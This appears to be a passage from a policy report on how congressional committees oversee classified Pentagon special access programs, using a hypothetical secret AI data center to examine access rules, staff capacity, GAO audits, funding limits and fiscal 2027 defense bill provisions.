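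The rules for staff are tighter and less clear. On each committee, "one professional staff member for both the majority and the minority party" may have access to all non-waived SAPs in its jurisdiction. DoD probably means one for each party, since each party's staff director makes requests, but the wording could also mean one person shared by both. The limit applies only to people who can see *all* the SAPs, so DoD might let a committee add another staff member to a single program, but the instruction is ambiguous.

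The four party leaders in Congress may each nominate one staff member for access to all DoD SAPs. Members' personal staff can't have access at all, so a senator who relies on an aide for advice about technology would have to read about the data center without that aide's help.

For a waived program, access narrows to each committee's chair, its senior minority member, its staff directors and one security manager. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can add anyone else. DoD presents the program's budget justification only to the staff directors, so even the chair may depend on a staff director's account of it.

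| Possible readers | Ordinary SAP | Waived SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the four defense committees | About 175 | 8 |
| Staff directors | 8 | 8 |
| Professional staff, one per party | 8 | 0 |
| Security managers | 4 | 4 |
| Party leaders' staff | 4 | Unclear |
| Total | About 200 | 20 to 24 |

Congress Docket's *Armed Services* page lists 57 members of the House Armed Services Committee. The total of 175 is based on that figure and on assumed sizes of about 27 for the Senate Armed Services Committee, about 60 for the House Appropriations Committee and about 30 for the Senate Appropriations Committee. If DoD counted only the defense subcommittees instead of the full appropriations committees, the total would be closer to 120.

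FAS also says eight members may hear about a waived program. But the U.S. Code section on SAPs lists the two defense appropriations subcommittees separately from their parent committees. Read that way, the law requires DoD to inform the holders of up to 12 posts. The count of eight could leave out Senator McConnell, who chairs the subcommittee that funds DoD but not the full committee.

### Time to read it

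Members and staff have to read SAP material in secure rooms. DoD accredits the rooms in the Capitol complex and manages the delivery of the material.

Suppose each of the 57 House Armed Services members wanted two hours alone with the report, in a room that was open for 20 hours a week. They would need

57 × 2 ÷ 20 = 5.7 weeks.

A joint briefing would be much quicker, but DoD would then choose what to present.

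The budget calendar gives Congress little time for questions. On April 20, 2026, Congress held a closed hearing on the fiscal 2027 budget for SAPs, according to the news site Legis1. The military services' detailed public budget documents were due the next day, so members could not yet compare the secret requests with them. House leaders introduced their defense authorization bill on May 13, 22 days after those documents were due.

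DoD is also late with information that isn't secret. In its statement on the fiscal 2027 appropriations bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee acknowledged only "modest improvement" in how promptly the executive branch sent budget details. The committee complained that DoD waited to request authority to sign multiyear contracts until it corrected its budget, months after submitting it.

A professional staff member has more time than a member of Congress, but also more programs to follow. If DoD had 200 SAPs and one staff member spent all 1,800 working hours in a year on them, each program would get nine hours. That might be enough to read the data center's cost estimate and ask about a sudden increase, but not to trace the center's invoices.

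### Who would understand it

The defense committees have small staffs for the size of the budget they oversee. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Majority Staff* (2026) lists 23 majority staff in April 2026, 21 minority staff in February and nine people who serve both parties. The House Armed Services Committee's *Committee Resolution No. 4* named 52 staff in January 2025. These 105 people, including clerks and research assistants, oversee a defense budget of more than $1 trillion, or about $10 billion per person. The appropriations committees have their own staff, who share the work.

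The Senate list also shows that each party has assigned AI to one person. The majority's AI specialist also covers cybersecurity, cloud computing, radio spectrum and military networks, among other subjects. The minority's specialist covers more than 20 subjects, including medical research and corporate mergers. Both may know a great deal about AI, but they can't spend most of the year on it.

This division of labor fits badly with DoD's access rule. On the majority side, one person covers AI, the budget director covers audits, a deputy staff director covers military construction, and a fourth covers weapons testing and shipbuilding. A thorough review of the data center would need all four. If DoD let only one of them see every SAP, that person would have to do the others' work without being able to show them the documents.

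A reader with some technical knowledge could catch errors that an excellent budget analyst would miss. Suppose DoD reported that the data center had finished a training run of 10^27 operations in two months. At the site's useful rate of 8 × 10^18 operations per second, the run would take

10^27 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. DoD would have needed roughly 24 times as much computing power, so either the figure was wrong or there were chips the report had not mentioned. The calculation takes a minute, but only for someone who knows to do it.

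Pay makes it harder to hire such people. Across all House committees, the median committee staff director earned $216,522 in 2024 and the median subcommittee staff director earned $189,699, both in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Both figures had fallen slightly since 2023 after inflation. Leading AI companies can pay experienced engineers several times as much.

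Staff turnover is another problem. Awan (2026) told a House appropriations subcommittee that when staff leave, Congress loses expertise and legislative capacity and spends time training their replacements. The loss is worse when only one person per party has full access. If that person stayed for four years and DoD took six months to approve a replacement, the position would be empty 11% of the time.

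*Testimony from Bradford Fitch to the Select Committee* describes an older comparison that suggests how uneven experience can be. The Congressional Management Foundation looked at three people who had worked on the same defense authorization bill. The executive branch's representative had 30 years of experience and earned nearly $200,000. An aide to a House Armed Services member had four years and earned a third as much. A defense contractor's lobbyist had 30 years and earned ten times the aide's salary. Three people are too few to represent everyone who works on these bills, and committee staff are often more experienced than members' aides. But members rely heavily on their aides, whom DoD would exclude from any SAP.

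### Help from Congress's own agencies

Congress has three agencies that could make up for some of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the most useful for a secret program because it employs auditors and its staff can get access to special access programs (SAPs), though only project by project.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a harder time with intelligence agencies, particularly when the defense committees need the information. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, said in 2019 that it had "more difficulties" when a request came from outside the intelligence committees (McClanahan, 2022, *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*). Dodaro thought GAO could do more to examine whether the agencies' investments gave good returns, a sensible question to ask about a $1 billion data center.

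Congressional staff don't always know about these limits. McClanahan describes a 2019 meeting at which an appropriations staff member argued that reform was unnecessary because intelligence agencies did not refuse GAO requests backed by an intelligence committee. The CIA's regulation told its staff to withhold some information from GAO even when a committee backed the request.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can help with the public side of the problem. For example, CRS (2026) compared both chambers' fiscal 2027 bills with DoD's request for selected weapons and found that the House would authorize $1.7 billion more than DoD requested. CRS could similarly explain how training compute works, and CBO could estimate what a commercial data center of the same size should cost.

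CRS and CBO could not easily do this for the secret site itself, because DoD's instruction has a procedure for giving GAO access to SAPs but none for them. A cleared staff member could still ask either agency a general question, such as the usual price of a 30-megawatt data center, without revealing why.

### What Congress can do with its doubts

If the figures look wrong, the committees can ask DoD for more documents, call officials to a closed hearing, order a GAO or inspector general review, or limit funding.

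Congress can limit spending in very specific ways, even in secret. Appropriators put their changes to classified programs in a classified annex, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee statement on the fiscal 2026 defense bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the classified schedule of authorized spending the status of public law. Congress could therefore let DoD spend $700 million on the data center and withhold the other $300 million until DoD reported the number of accelerators.

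The Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 applies similar pressure in public. It would limit funds for Alpha-1 Development Activities, the budget line for DoD's AI Pace Setting Projects. It would also limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees DoD's AI office.

Withholding money works best when a program needs new money. It gives Congress less influence over a data center that DoD has already paid for or that was funded through reconciliation. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, DoD had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. Congress could therefore still have attached conditions to the rest by passing a new law.

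Hearings are quicker than reviews by GAO or an inspector general, but they depend on witnesses who know the answer and give it. A review can check the answer against records.

### When oversight worked and when it failed

Congressional pressure can change a secret organization, as it did at the National Reconnaissance Office. After overseers found billions of unspent dollars in the agency's hidden reserve in 1995, it lost its top two officials and some of the money.

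The Navy's secret A-12 aircraft program shows that an official can mislead Congress in good faith. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was broadly on track. Within weeks, the contractors told the Navy that the aircraft would be late and would cost more than the contract's ceiling. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991. He had relied on optimistic information from his subordinates, so a committee that questioned only him would have learned nothing more. An auditor who compared the contractors' costs with their progress might have found the problem.

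According to FAS, the House Armed Services Committee concluded that year that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support." Such complaints later became less common, which FAS attributes partly to more standardized management of special access programs and partly to changes in Congress. The decline in complaints is therefore only weak evidence that oversight improved.

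Officials sometimes tell Congress nothing about a program. In June 2009, CIA director Leon Panetta informed the intelligence committees about a secret counterterrorism program that the agency had kept from them since 2001. Seven Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee then wrote that senior CIA officials had concealed significant actions from all members of Congress. The committees learned of the program because a new director chose to tell them, not through their reports or hearings.

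Congress's relations with DoD have also been poor recently. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between lawmakers and DoD. This evidence is mostly about public disputes, but committees that struggle to get answers about unclassified programs are unlikely to get them more easily about classified ones.

### Is a small informed group enough?

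Supporters of tight access can point out that every additional reader raises the risk of a leak. If each reader had a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18% with 200 readers and 2% with 20. DoD may also be more candid with a few leaders it trusts. Committee chairs tend to have long experience, and they can threaten a program's budget without telling anyone else why.

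But Congress adds only a small part of the risk if many other people already know the secret. A data center needs engineers, builders, guards and suppliers. If 1,000 of them had access, the yearly chance of a leak, on the same assumption, would be 63.2% before anyone in Congress knew about the site, and adding eight technical staff would raise it to 63.5%. For a program with only 50 insiders, the same eight people would raise the risk from 4.9% to 5.6%, which is a stronger reason for caution. Real people aren't equally likely to leak, so these figures are useful only for comparison.

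A small group's main weakness is that it may be unable to check what it hears. In July 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's secret surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or lawyers. He therefore felt unable to evaluate the program fully, much less endorse it.

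A committee chair told about a waived AI data center would be in much the same position. The chair could ask whether the data center was safe, lawful and worth $1 billion, but would probably have to accept the program's answers. Eight people receive the same briefing, so they don't provide eight independent checks.

A small group of members can therefore be adequate for deciding whether the country should have a program, since that is largely a political judgment. It is much less suited to confirming how many chips the program has or whether a model passed its tests. For those tasks, Congress could keep the group small and add one or two technical experts.

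### What the 2026 defense bills would change

Congress was considering several relevant provisions in the defense authorization bills for fiscal 2027. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The proposals in the table come from the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as it left committee, and *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

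| Proposal | Chamber | What it could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for Top Secret and SAP networks | House | DoD's plans for AI computing in secret programs | A count of installed chips |
| AI incident and vulnerability reporting | House | A record of failures during testing and use | Independent checks that programs report everything |
| New policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems | House | Audit requirements for AI that influences the use of force | Evidence that programs comply |
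| More reports and budget justification books | Senate | Possibly more detail on planned purchases | Proof of what DoD received |
| Demand forecast for AI | Senate | A figure to compare with purchases | A record of actual use |
| Data center roadmap for military bases | Senate | Possibly the planned sites | Any secret sites DoD left out |

The House roadmap is the most directly relevant because it would cover both secret networks and AI computing. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summary describes it as a plan to make the networks more resilient and compatible and to improve their AI infrastructure.

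Current rules for autonomous weapons generally don't cover a model that only suggests targets to analysts. The House's policy update would cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, and DoD would have to set requirements for testing and auditability. The incident program would also help, but the committee's summary doesn't mention any duty to report incidents to Congress.

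Other provisions could make oversight harder. The House bill would let DoD use any of its main types of funds at any stage of a software program. This would spare managers a lot of paperwork, but it would be harder to tell from the account that paid for an AI tool whether DoD was developing, buying or running it. The bill would also speed up the deployment of AI models, which could leave less time for testing. The Senate bill would repeal a requirement for GAO to review missile defense purchases, although the missile defense program Golden Dome is one of DoD's largest and most secretive new programs.

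For intelligence programs, a House committee has approved a bill that would spend much more on access to frontier AI models and expand oversight, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The Senate's intelligence bill would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the intelligence committees. That guidance could help an engineer who knows that a report to Congress is false but does not know how to describe the problem lawfully. A Senate intelligence bill has also proposed that inspectors general review efforts to reform SAPs and their intelligence equivalents.

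### Adding people who can check

No section title in either defense bill mentions technical staff for Congress. More reports would therefore go to the same few readers, who already have little time for the ones they receive.

Congress could start by asking DoD to clarify the rule on professional staff. If DoD confirmed that committees could add specialists to individual SAPs, the Senate committee's AI and audit staff could both examine the data center without seeing every other secret program. If DoD refused, Congress could pass a law giving committees that right.

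Hiring one cleared AI specialist per party on each of the four defense committees would add eight people. Even if all eight earned as much as the median House committee staff director, their salaries would come to

8 × $216,522 = $1.7 million a year,

or about 0.006% of the AI Arsenal request. Congress might find it easier to recruit a smaller team that served all four committees, though the majority and minority would then have to trust the same advisers. Higher pay would help to keep them, and Awan suggests using pay data to find the jobs that staff are most likely to leave.

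McClanahan would rely more on GAO. He wants Congress to enact a provision the House passed in 2010 that would confirm GAO's authority over intelligence agencies. He argues that it would be revenue neutral because it would not give GAO any new responsibilities. GAO would still need to give up other work to do more audits, but its auditors could examine contracts and invoices in a way that eight committee specialists could not.

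The two proposals would work better together. A committee specialist could notice that DoD's reported training run needed 24 times as many chips as the site contained, and GAO could then look for the missing chips. For a waived program, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would still have to approve the specialist's access, unless Congress changed that rule as well.
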